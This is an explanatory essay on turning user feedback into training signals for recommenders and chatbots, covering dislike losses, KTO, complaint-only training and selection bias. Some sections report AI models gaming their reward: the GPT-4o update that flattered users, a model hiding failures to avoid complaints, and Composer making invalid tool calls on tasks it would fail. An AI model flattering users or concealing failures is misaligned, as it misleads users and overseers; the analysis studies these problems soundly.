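The volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each, on any subject, and otherwise used YouTube as usual. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) tested more persistent complaints about a single subject. Its automated accounts each watched 40 videos on one of four subjects, such as antitheism or right-wing politics. Each account then repeated one action up to 40 times to try to get rid of that subject.

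"Not interested" worked best here, although it was one of the weakest buttons in Mozilla's experiment. It removed 88% of the subject's recommendations from the homepage, compared with 77% for deleting videos from the watch history and 49% for "Don't recommend channel". Much of the contrast with Mozilla's result is probably due to repetition and to the automated accounts not watching similar videos afterward. Blocking channels was less effective because other channels on the same subject took their place.

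The percentages are rough, since the researchers tested each button on only five accounts per subject and recorded ten homepage recommendations from each. None of the buttons had a detectable effect on the recommendations beside a playing video, where Mozilla had also found weaker effects.

Few people would press a feedback button 40 times, and many don't know which one to press. Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults and found that 44% did not know "Not interested" existed. Only 35% knew about "Don't recommend channel", although people who had used it rated it the most effective.

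In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of skipping TikTok videos and marking them "Not Interested". They copied one account's viewing history to several new accounts, so that later differences in the feeds would mostly reflect what each account did next. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". This last share was not clearly different from that of an account with no history.

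In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in ten, and the researchers found no clear difference in the other five. Some accounts then began watching the topic again. Among those that had skipped it, the topic appeared significantly more often in 11 of 15 runs than it did for accounts that kept skipping. This happened less often after "Not Interested".

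Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. The word fits someone who is trying to give up betting, but a person who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind, and viewing data can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

Audit findings can go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that repeating earlier audits after three years gave significantly different results. TikTok's own records also suggested that the recommender may ignore explicit actions in some audits. If so, a button could appear to have no effect in an audit only because TikTok did not count the audit's presses.

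### Training a recommender on dislikes

Google's engineers could change the recommender itself. Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, worked on the retrieval model of a short-form content platform with billions of users. The model had learned only from items that users liked or watched. The researchers added a second term to its loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

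loss = −Σ r × log(p) − Σ w × log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the model would recommend an item. The first sum covers items with positive feedback, weighted by r, and the second covers items that users rejected, weighted by w. If p is 0.5 for a rejected video, its term in the second sum is 0.69w. Lowering p to 0.1 reduces that term to 0.11w.

Keeping log(p) and giving rejected videos a negative weight would be simpler, but training would then push hardest on videos the model had already almost stopped recommending, because log(p) falls without limit as p approaches zero. At p = 0.001, the slope of log(p) is 1,000, while the slope of log(1 − p) is about −1.

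To measure how the model responded to a dislike, the researchers ran 2,000 simulations:

1. A simulated user goes through 49 recommended items.
2. The simulation then splits in two. In one branch, the user spends a long time on the 50th item. In the other, the user does the same and also dislikes it.
3. The researchers count how many of the next recommendations share the item's subject or creator, and compare the branches.

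They also tested the models on real users:

| How the model used dislikes | Similar subject after a dislike | Same creator after a dislike | Dislike rate on the real homepage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | No change | No change | Baseline |
| As part of the user's history | −22.7% | −22.8% | −0.34% (could be chance) |
| In the history and in training | −60.8% | −64.1% | −2.44% |

The real effect was much smaller than the simulated one, partly because later stages of the system were already filtering out unwanted items. The simulation also covers only the moment after a dislike, whereas the homepage rate covers all users. Repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.6% among real users. This fall in complaints is easier to interpret than one on an ordinary dashboard, because both groups had the same buttons and should have been equally willing to press them.

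Training on skips, which are far more common than dislikes, raised the platform's measure of overall enjoyment by 0.40%. The gain was small, but skipping takes no extra effort and doesn't depend on users finding a button.

Later work has looked at why people complain. Chen, Chen and colleagues describe a user who liked food videos but rejected one of people barbecuing rabbits. Hiding all food videos would have been the wrong response. The researchers collected about 1,000 explanations of dislikes from users of Tencent News, a Chinese news service, and trained language models to predict whether a user would reject an item and why. In live use, the system reduced quick skips by 9.4%, though this figure doesn't measure how often it identified the right reason.

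### Using a complaint as an anchor

A developer who trains on likes, dislikes and skips has to decide how much each should count. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) tried to work this out from data on Twitter's notifications, which users could reject by pressing "See less often". Its method treats this rare complaint as an anchor, a signal whose relation to value the developer is willing to assume. The assumption here was that nobody presses the button on a notification they value. The method then infers the value of common behaviours partly from how often they accompany a complaint.

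It needs three further assumptions about complaints:

- Whatever else users have done, they complain at different rates about notifications they value and ones they don't.
- Pressing the button doesn't cause any of the other behaviours.
- A complaint is equally strong evidence of low value whether or not the user clicked first.

The researchers also assumed that users valued half of the notifications chosen by Twitter's algorithm and none of those that Twitter had sent at random. Suppose the algorithm sends 10,000 notifications, which receive 2,000 clicks and 100 complaints, 30 of them after a click. A simplified version of the calculation has four steps:

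1. Split the notifications into 5,000 that users valued and 5,000 that they didn't. All 100 complaints belong to the second group.
2. Look at the random notifications. If users clicked on 14% of those, they should also have clicked on 14% of the 5,000 they didn't value, which is 700.
3. Subtract these from the 2,000 clicks. The other 1,300 were on valued notifications, so a click implies a 65% chance of value.
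4. Treat the 30 complaints after a click as a sample of the 700 unvalued clicks. If three of those 30 users stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds, so did about 70 of the 700. If 700 users in total stayed that long after clicking, 630 of them valued the notification, and a long stay implies a 90% chance of value.

The second step is necessary because people often click on a notification to see what it is before rejecting it. An earlier version of the model left this out. In the example, it would assume that users click on 30% of the notifications they don't value, since 30 of the 100 complaints followed a click. That would make 1,500 of the 2,000 clicks worthless, and a click would seem to lower the chance of value from 50% to 25%. Milli and colleagues found the same problem in Twitter's data:

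| Behaviour | Implied chance of value, ignoring clicks before complaints | Implied chance of value, allowing for them |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 31.6% | 65.2% |
| Watched the video | 25.4% | 77.2% |
| Stayed over 6 seconds | 26.4% | 80.2% |
| Clicked on a link in the tweet | 32.0% | 83.6% |
| Replied | 57.0% | 93.2% |
| Stayed over 12 seconds | 24.5% | 94.8% |

The model can correct for this kind of selective complaining because it includes the clicks, which Twitter recorded. Other kinds would go unnoticed. Suppose people who reply angrily to a tweet feel they have complained enough and never press the button. No complaint would then come with a reply, so the model would count every reply as a sign that the person valued the tweet. The 93.2% for replies may therefore be too high. Similarly, if most complaints come from people who read quickly, the model will underestimate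 how long everyone else spends on tweets they don't want.

The percentages also depend on the assumption that users value none of the random notifications. If users valued 20% of them, the same click rates would imply a 75% chance that a user valued a notification they clicked. The developer also has to supply the share of the algorithm's notifications that users value, here 50%, so the method can't estimate how satisfied users are overall. It is better suited to ranking behaviours. Milli and colleagues mainly checked that the results looked sensible, and suggested comparing them with survey answers.

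### Predicting the answers of people nobody asked

A survey measures value more directly, but no platform can ask about every video. Facebook asks a few people and uses their answers to train a model that predicts everyone else's, as Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains:

1. Each day, Facebook picks viewing sessions at random and asks how well the video just shown matches the viewer's interests, on a scale of one to five. It collects thousands of answers a day.
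2. Meta weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response, and converts each one to a yes or no.
3. A small model learns to predict the yes or no. Its inputs include the main ranking model's existing predictions of what the user will do.
4. The small model scores videos for all users, including those who have never seen the survey. Videos with a high score get a modest boost in the ranking, and those with a low score move down.

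Meta compared the model with its earlier rules for guessing people's interests:

| Measure | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Predicted matches that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Real matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

In a live test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Google also uses a model to estimate satisfaction. When Wang and colleagues trained on dislikes in the platform's immersive feed, "satisfied consumption" stayed the same and "unsatisfied consumption" fell by 0.35%.

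When some viewers skip a survey, a model trained on the answers can learn the wrong preferences. Suppose viewers like 60% of comedy clips and 50% of documentaries. Comedy viewers are equally likely to answer the survey whether or not they liked the clip, but documentary viewers are five times as likely to answer if they liked what they watched, because bored viewers swipe past the question. The survey then shows 60% approval for comedy and 83% for documentaries, so the model promotes documentaries to everyone.

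Propensity weighting the answers by age or country wouldn't fix this example, because bored viewers swipe away in every group. Meta says its weighted data accurately reflect users' preferences, but also lists reducing bias in the survey's sampling and delivery as future work.

The live test has a similar weakness. If the same kinds of people answer surveys before and after the change, ratings could rise because the model has learned to please them, without helping anyone else. The rise in engagement is some evidence against this, since engagement data cover all users, though people also engage with things they would rather not see.

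### When engagement and stated preferences differ

Milli and colleagues' 2023 study of Twitter's main feed compared the ranking algorithm's selections with what people said they wanted. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them. Because the researchers asked about every tweet, the comparison didn't depend on which tweets prompted people to respond. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

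Overall, people liked the tweets the algorithm chose slightly more than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18. The political tweets it chose were also much angrier than the newest ones, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm chooses the tweets than when the newest come first. A developer who looked only at time spent would have missed that people didn't want the political tweets the algorithm chose.

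The researchers then re-ranked each person's set of about 20 tweets by that person's answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan. However, most of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by stated preference could therefore reinforce people's existing views. Civil tweets from the other side were scarce in this pool, half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen, but a platform with more tweets to choose from might find more of them.

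### What carries over to chatbots

A feed can respond to a complaint by showing something else. But a person who gives a thumbs-down to an AI system's answer about their tax return still needs help with it, so telling them less about taxes would make things worse.

Feeds also let developers compare items. Someone who skips three videos and watches the fourth has shown which of the four they prefer, and thousands of other people may see the same videos. A chatbot usually writes one answer for one person, so its developer doesn't learn whether that person would have preferred a different answer and can't average many people's reactions to the same answer.

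A developer can easily adapt the responsiveness test by running the same conversation twice, with a complaint added to one copy, and comparing the next answers. Researchers have already done something close to survey prediction for the coding agent OpenHands, by predicting star ratings for unrated sessions. This approach has the same problem with non-response as Facebook's model.

The anchor method is harder to apply to chatbots. A thumbs-down could serve as the anchor, provided the statistical model allowed for people who ask a follow-up question before pressing it. But Twitter could estimate the value of a click because it had sent some notifications at random, and a chatbot can't do the same because random answers would be useless. Answers from an older, weaker model could provide the comparison instead, but the developer would have to know how often users valued those answers, which thumbs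 ratings alone can't establish.

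## Turning user feedback into training updates

To stop a chatbot from repeating a bad answer, its developer usually has to change the model. Suppose a user asks what 350°F is in Celsius, is told 220, and presses thumbs-down instead of writing a correction. The developer then has to log, filter and label that press, train on it, and test and release the updated model. The developer may drop the press at several of these steps.

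### From the click to a new model

Two companies have described most of this process. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor updates its coding model, Composer.

**Logging.** The product saves the conversation, the answer and the user's reaction. The version of the model that wrote the answer matters because a newer version may no longer make the same mistake. Cursor trains almost entirely on reactions to the current version. It says older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

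**Filtering.** Meta removes conversations that fail privacy or safety checks, then thins out very similar prompts. It also limits any one character to 3% of the data. If 100 people complain about the same temperature conversion, thinning may leave only a few of their complaints. This makes the training data more varied but hides how common the fault was. Filtering can also cause bad behavior. When Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, its model Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it would probably fail.

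Meta trained a separate classifier for each of several reactions, including thumbs-up, thumbs-down and continuing the conversation within ten minutes. The label is 1 if the user reacted that way and 0 if not.

The thumbs-down on "220" would help Meta's classifier predict which answers people reject, but it would have had no effect on the final model. Meta ended up using only the classifiers that predict a thumbs-up or whether the user continues the conversation, and only to select training examples. To create these examples, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best one becomes an example to imitate if its score is high enough. The main reward came from paid annotators who compared pairs of answers, because user reactions were noisy even after heavy filtering. Our user's question could still have been useful, since annotators worked partly on real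 conversations.

Cursor uses reactions more directly, by converting them into rewards and calculating from those how to adjust all of Composer's weights. Single reactions are so noisy that Cursor needs large batches of them to make progress.

**Testing.** Cursor checks each update for regressions on its own coding tests. Meta uses standard benchmarks and annotators, and measures how often its reward models prefer the new version's answers to the old version's. This last test can mislead. For one version, a reward model preferred the new answers 70.7% of the time on users' prompts but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. When real users tried that version, an engagement measure fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model has overfitted to the reward model.

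A reward model can still predict user reactions accurately if no one has optimized against it yet. Han and colleagues compared ten versions of Meta's chatbot that had not been trained to attract heart reactions. Their reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions from real users, though heart reactions are not the same as satisfaction.

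**Release.** Meta gave each new version to a random group of users for a week and compared that group with users of the existing version. Seven of the eight versions it tested after the public launch increased engagement. OpenAI tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one update, so the combined update needs its own tests. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, while Meta released eight in about nine months.

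### Why training usually needs two answers

The standard way to train a reward model is to show someone two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The model gives each answer a score, r, and the scores predict the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If a reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both leaves the prediction unchanged. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the chatbot without a reward model, but its formula also compares two answers.

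Comparing answers to the same prompt also removes the prompt's effect on ratings. People may press thumbs-down more often after tax questions than after requests for jokes, however good the answers are, but this doesn't favour either of two answers to the same tax question.

In ordinary use, a chatbot gives one answer to a question and receives at most one rating. If a user gives the answer "220" a thumbs-down, the developer has no second answer to the same question to compare it with, and another user's thumbs-up on a poem doesn't help. The developer could generate a second answer and assume it is better, but has little reason to believe that without a written correction.

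### Learning from single verdicts

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss that needs only one answer and a label of good or bad. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For each example, the loss is:

- good answer: λ_D − λ_D × σ(β(r − z))
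- bad answer: λ_U − λ_U × σ(β(z − r))

Training minimizes the average over all examples. The symbols mean the following:

- r is log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability before this round of training. If training has made the answer less likely, r is negative.
- z is the reference point, the average of r over the answers that the current model would write. It measures how far the model as a whole has moved.
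- β controls how quickly the loss levels off. The researchers suggest 0.1 as a default.
- λ_D and λ_U are the weights for good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") answers.

The thumbs-down on "220" shows how the loss changes, with β and λ_U set to 1 and z set to 0 for simplicity. Before training, r is 0 and the loss is 0.5. The loss falls to 0.33 if the probability of "220" halves, and to 0.09 if it drops to a tenth of its original value. Reducing the probability further lowers the loss only slightly.

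The reference point, z, discourages broad changes to the model. If training makes a praised answer more likely by shifting the model's behaviour everywhere, z also rises and the loss barely improves.

The loss also levels off in the other direction, so the model learns little from a thumbs-down on an answer it strongly favours. This helps if the user pressed the wrong button, but if the complaint was justified, the model may keep making the mistake.

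Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO by splitting existing pairs of answers into separate good and bad examples. On school-level maths problems, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for one trained with DPO. When they kept only one answer from each pair, which halved the data, KTO still scored 50.0%. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on the same kind of single label to make reasoning models more factual. These results show that training can work without pairs, but the KTO labels came from research datasets rather than from buttons in a product.

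### Why equal counts can still mislead

Good and bad examples are rarely equally common, so Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights that satisfy this rule:

1 ≤ (λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) ≤ 1.5

Here n_D and n_U are the numbers of good and bad examples. With 45 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, and λ_U set to 1, λ_D should be between 1.11 and 1.67. In one experiment, the researchers threw away 90% of the good examples and set λ_D to 13.33. The model still did better than one trained with DPO on the full data. *SLIME* (2026) therefore describes KTO as able to handle extreme imbalances.

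But the researchers discarded those examples at random, so the remaining ones were representative. Users who press thumbs-up are not a random sample of satisfied users. Suppose half of the 10,000 conversations had short answers and half had long ones. Dissatisfied users complain 5% of the time in both groups, but satisfied users are about nine times as likely to press thumbs-up for a long answer, perhaps because it looks like more work went into it.

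| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Satisfied users | 4,800 (96%) | 4,200 (84%) |
| Thumbs-up | 5 | 40 |
| Thumbs-down | 10 | 40 |
| Thumbs-up after weighting | 5.6 to 8.3 | 44 to 67 |

The totals are still 45 and 50, and 90% of users are still satisfied. Yet with any weight in the recommended range, short answers receive more disapproval than approval, while the reverse is true for long answers. Training would favour the style that satisfied fewer people. No choice of λ_D and λ_U fixes this, because long answers always have twice as much praise per complaint as short ones.

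Copying rare examples has the same limitation. Han and colleagues included extra heart reactions in their training data to bring them to 10% of the examples. If people give hearts to affectionate messages more readily than to useful code, affectionate messages will still be over-represented among the examples with hearts.

To correct the example, each thumbs-up for a short answer would have to count as 960 satisfied users, and each one for a long answer as 105. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention that more complex weights are possible, so KTO could use such numbers, but the developer would have to get them from a survey. They also warn that training on feedback may fit a model to an unrepresentative part of the population. When feedback conflicts, KTO with equal weights tends to favour the majority of those who responded.

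### Training on complaints alone

If a product has only a complaint button, n_D is zero and no value of λ_D can balance the data. The developer knows that "220" should become less likely, but the probability it loses could go to 180, another wrong temperature or nonsense. Because the same weights produce all of a model's answers, training strongly against bad answers can also make good ones worse.

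The usual remedy is to keep the new model close to the old one. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, train a model to maximize:

−(average of log π(y|x) over rejected answers) − β × KL(π_ref, π)

The first term rises as rejected answers become less likely. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty grows quickly if the new model stops giving answers that the old one gave often. Here β sets the penalty's strength and is not the β in KTO.

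For a single question, the best solution makes each answer's new probability proportional to β times its old probability, minus its share of the complaints. Suppose the old model answers 180 in 70% of cases, 220 in 20% and 200 in 10%, and users complain about both wrong answers at the same rate.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | 180°C | 220°C | 200°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 20% | 10% |
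| 10 | 78% | 15% | 7% |
| 4 | 93% | 4% | 2% |
| 3.33 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At 3.33, which is 1 divided by the fraction of answers that were wrong (0.30), training removes exactly the wrong answers. Below 3.33 there is no stable solution, because the model can always improve its score by pushing the probability of wrong answers closer to zero.

The old model's probabilities determine where training moves the probability it takes from reported answers, so this works only if most of the unreported answers are good. Suppose users complain about 220 but not about 200, because at 200 the cake comes out only slightly too dark. With β at 5, training removes 220 and raises 180 to 87.5%, but it also makes the unreported fault more common by raising 200 from 10% to 12.5%.

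Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies that had to stand, walk and run. Models learned well from bad examples alone when the penalty was strong enough, but could quickly collapse when it was too weak. The researchers also trained a robot policy to stack objects, using recordings that included many failures. The policy earned an average reward of 24 when it imitated all the recordings and 27 when it imitated only the good ones. Imitating all of them while also training against the bad ones earned 77, and extra training on the good ones raised this to 93. The researchers had arranged the data to make the effect strong, and say it may be smaller in more natural settings.

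They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model. It generated four answers to each prompt, and a reward model labelled the best two good and the worst two bad. The model could learn from the bad answers alone, again only with a strong penalty, but it learned faster from good and bad answers together. But the reward model rated every answer, while real users leave most bad answers unreported, so complaints give a much less complete list of what to avoid.

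### What to do with silent conversations

The developer also has to decide what to do with the 9,905 silent conversations. There are three main options.

**Discard them.** Training then uses only the 95 explicit verdicts. This avoids guessing, but keeps all the selection bias.

A developer can **count silence as weak approval**, for example by treating each silent conversation as a tenth of a thumbs-up. Silence then adds about 990 units of approval, compared with 45 from actual thumbs-up. This helps in the example because dissatisfied users complain at the same rate about both styles, so the style with fewer complaints is the better one.

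Of the silent users, 950 were dissatisfied, and their conversations add 95 units of approval for failed answers, compared with 50 units of disapproval from complaints. If an answer disappointed all 1,000 users who received it, 50 would complain and 950 would stay silent, and training would still favour it. Preventing this at a 5% complaint rate would require counting each silence as less than about a twentieth of a thumbs-up.

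Developers can **weight silence by the estimated probability** that the user is satisfied. If a silent user has a 90.4% chance of being satisfied, the conversation enters training twice, as a good example with a weight of 0.904 and as a bad one with a weight of 0.096. The table shows what share of the total weight counts as approval under each option.

| Treatment of silence | Short answers | Long answers | All answers |
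|---|---|---|---|
| True satisfaction | 96% | 84% | 90% |
| Discard | 33% | 50% | 47% |
| A tenth of a thumbs-up | 98% | 93% | 95% |
| Same probability for everyone (90.4%) | 90.2% | 89.8% | 90% |
| Separate probabilities (96.2% and 84.6%) | 96% | 84% | 90% |

Using the same probability for everyone gets the average right but hides almost all of the difference between the two styles. Separate probabilities give the correct results, but the developer can't calculate them from the thumbs. Small errors also matter because raising the probability by one percentage point moves 99 conversations' worth of weight from bad to good, more than all the explicit feedback combined.

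Partial statistical corrections can make predictions worse. In the ImplicitRM experiments, Wang and colleagues tried ordinary inverse-propensity weighting while still treating every unlabelled answer as disliked. The weighting helped little on two datasets and lowered R² from 0.118 to 0.055 on the third.

The third option is best if the developer has a random survey that covers the main kinds of conversation. Without one, discarding silence is safer than treating it as approval, especially for answers whose faults users are unlikely to notice. The developer should then keep in mind that the model was trained only on the opinions of users who press the feedback buttons.

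### Asking users to compare two answers

ChatGPT's comparison mode avoids the problem of missing pairs because users choose between two answers to the same prompt. Users wrote the prompt themselves, so they often know better than a paid annotator what they wanted. But nobody checks whether they read both answers before clicking.

Cai and Li propose identifying careless users by having users choose between answers from two models, one known to be better on average. Attentive users should choose the better model's answers more often, while careless users should choose each model's answers about half the time.

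Suppose attentive users would prefer the stronger model 74% of the time. In 50 comparisons, a fully attentive user would choose it about 37 times and a random clicker about 25 times. Someone who chose it 31 times would have an estimated attentiveness of 0.5, halfway between the two. With only five comparisons, the expected numbers are 3.7 and 2.5, so luck could easily make an attentive user look like a random clicker, or the reverse.

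To make better use of limited data, Cai and Li estimate everyone's attentiveness together:

1. Start with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users.
2. Combine that guess with each user's choices to estimate how attentive that user is.
3. Use these estimates to improve the guess about users in general.
4. Repeat until the numbers settle, then train only on choices from the more attentive users.

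The experiments used 400 simulated users, who each made 50 comparisons. In one test, 80% of users were almost fully attentive and the rest mostly clicked at random. A model trained with DPO on all the choices beat the original model 63% of the time. Training only on choices from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised this win rate to 67%. On a second set of prompts, the same filtering raised it from 67% to 73%. In other tests, filtering raised the win rate by one to six percentage points.

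Filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users both split their choices evenly. Careless users are easier to spot when one model is much better than the other, but Cai and Li point out that such pairs can be less useful for training. They also found that strict filtering could remove too much data, and that the best cut-off depended on how many users were careless.

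In these simulations, a reward model determined the attentive users' choices, so they all had the same preferences. Real users' preferences differ. Someone who reads both answers carefully and often prefers the weaker model's shorter ones would look like a random clicker, and the filter would remove their choices. The method could therefore filter out careless clicks but introduce a selection bias against unusual preferences. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account when preferences differ, but the developer would need enough comparisons from each group to tell an unusual preference from a careless click.

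## What models learn when user reactions are the reward

How often users complain about a deployed system depends on how often it fails and how often people complain when it does:

P(complaint) = P(failure) × P(complaint given failure)

A failure here is an answer that doesn't do what the user needed, whether or not the user notices. Leaving aside complaints about good answers, a model rewarded for avoiding complaints can earn the reward by failing less often or by making users less likely to complain when it fails.

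### Two ways to get fewer complaints

People complain about a failure only if they notice it and bother to report it. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations. Users notice half the failures and report 10% of those, so the developer receives 50 complaints. Training could halve that number in any of three ways. In the table, users are satisfied unless they notice a failure.

| What changes | Failures | Failures that users notice | Share of those they report | Complaints | True satisfaction (q) |
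|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 500 | 10% | 50 | 95% |
| The chatbot fails less often | 500 | 250 | 10% | 25 | 97.5% |
| Failures become harder to notice | 1,000 | 250 | 10% | 25 | 97.5% |
| Users become less willing to report | 1,000 | 500 | 5% | 25 | 95% |

Failures might become harder to notice because the chatbot no longer expresses uncertainty, so wrong answers look as reliable as right ones. Users might report fewer failures because the chatbot has become so friendly that complaining feels rude.

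A survey of randomly chosen users would show whether they were only reporting less, because satisfaction would then stay at 95%. It wouldn't distinguish better answers from better-hidden failures, because satisfaction would rise to 97.5% in both cases. To distinguish those, the developer has to check a sample of the answers.

The reward does not favour fixing a failure over making it harder to notice, and a model can often find a more pleasing tone more easily than the right answer to a hard question. When failures become harder to notice, the share that nobody reports rises from 95% to 97.5%, but the complaints do not reveal this because all 25 that still arrive are about real faults.

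### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI later said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions in response. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

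OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The combined update generally did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test (a comparison of two versions on different users) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

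The company was less sure why the model became sycophantic. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. It believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

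An extra signal could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on the primary signal | Weight on thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The primary signal scores the candid answer higher in both rows, but in the second row its weight is no longer large enough to give that answer the higher total reward. OpenAI did not publish its reward weights or report training the same update without the thumbs data. That comparison would have directly tested its explanation.

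Other evidence suggests that the new signal wasn't the only cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March, before the update, from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable*, The Decoder's summary of their New York Times investigation, describes this apparent praise as a warning sign, because the chatbot had been validating delusions. User feedback may still have contributed to the earlier problem, since OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company already used thumbs ratings to teach its models how to behave.

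The accounts also differ on what the testers said. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The Decoder says the team in charge of the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If The Decoder is right, OpenAI overruled a much more specific warning than the one it described.

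In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer time frame helps only if the developer measures the right thing. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT's managers already treated daily and weekly return rates as key measures of success, and the sycophantic version did well in A/B tests because people came back more often. Someone who relies on a flattering chatbot may return every day. A sycophantic model can therefore do well on thumbs ratings, A/B tests and return rates, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a model is good.

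### Whether approval should be a reward at all

One response to the episode is that developers should use binary approval only to assess models, never to reward them. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, an essay critical of OpenAI's account, argues that using thumbs ratings or A/B tests as feedback will increase sycophancy "up to an absurd level". Developers can't tell from a thumbs-up whether the user liked an answer because it was right or because it was pleasant. This may matter little when the ratings are used lightly, but training on them pushes a model toward whatever earns approval, including pleasant answers that are wrong.

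OpenAI takes a more favourable view of thumbs data, saying the signal "is often useful" because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is a good reason to investigate thumbs-downs, and the earlier examples support it. It's a weaker reason to reward a model for avoiding them, since a model can also do that by never telling users anything unwelcome. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, but it didn't promise in either of its statements to stop using thumbs as a reward.

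Banning user approval as a reward wouldn't remove the pressure toward flattery if developers still used approval to choose which models to release. A company that trains ten candidates without user feedback and releases the one that gets the most thumbs-up still selects for flattery, though less strongly than if it had trained on millions of ratings. The A/B test of GPT-4o selected for flattery in this way and helped get a sycophantic model released.

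An absolute ban would also rule out some uses of approval that seem to work well, such as Cursor's training of its autocomplete tool. The user's ability to judge the result seems to matter more than whether the feedback is binary. A programmer can usually see whether a suggested line is the one they were about to type, but a person who asks whether to confront their boss may not know for weeks whether the advice was good.

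### Cursor's accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor trains Tab, its tool for suggesting edits, with a reward based on programmers' choices. In a simplified version that Jackson and colleagues describe, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

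At p = 0.4, a suggestion is worth 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. At p = 0.2, it is worth −0.05, so the model does better by showing nothing. Cursor can therefore set the threshold through the rewards, without building a separate model to predict acceptance. The real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and the chance to make more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* notes that showing fewer suggestions can raise the acceptance rate even if their quality stays the same. Suppose programmers accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions. If the new model withheld 210 that they would have rejected and changed nothing else, they would accept 300 of 790. The acceptance rate would rise from 30% to 38%, a relative increase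 of 27%.

If Cursor's 28% is also relative, nearly all of it could come from better timing. But the model would have had to withhold almost no good suggestions, so the suggestions themselves probably improved too. Either way, programmers get about as many useful suggestions with fewer interruptions.

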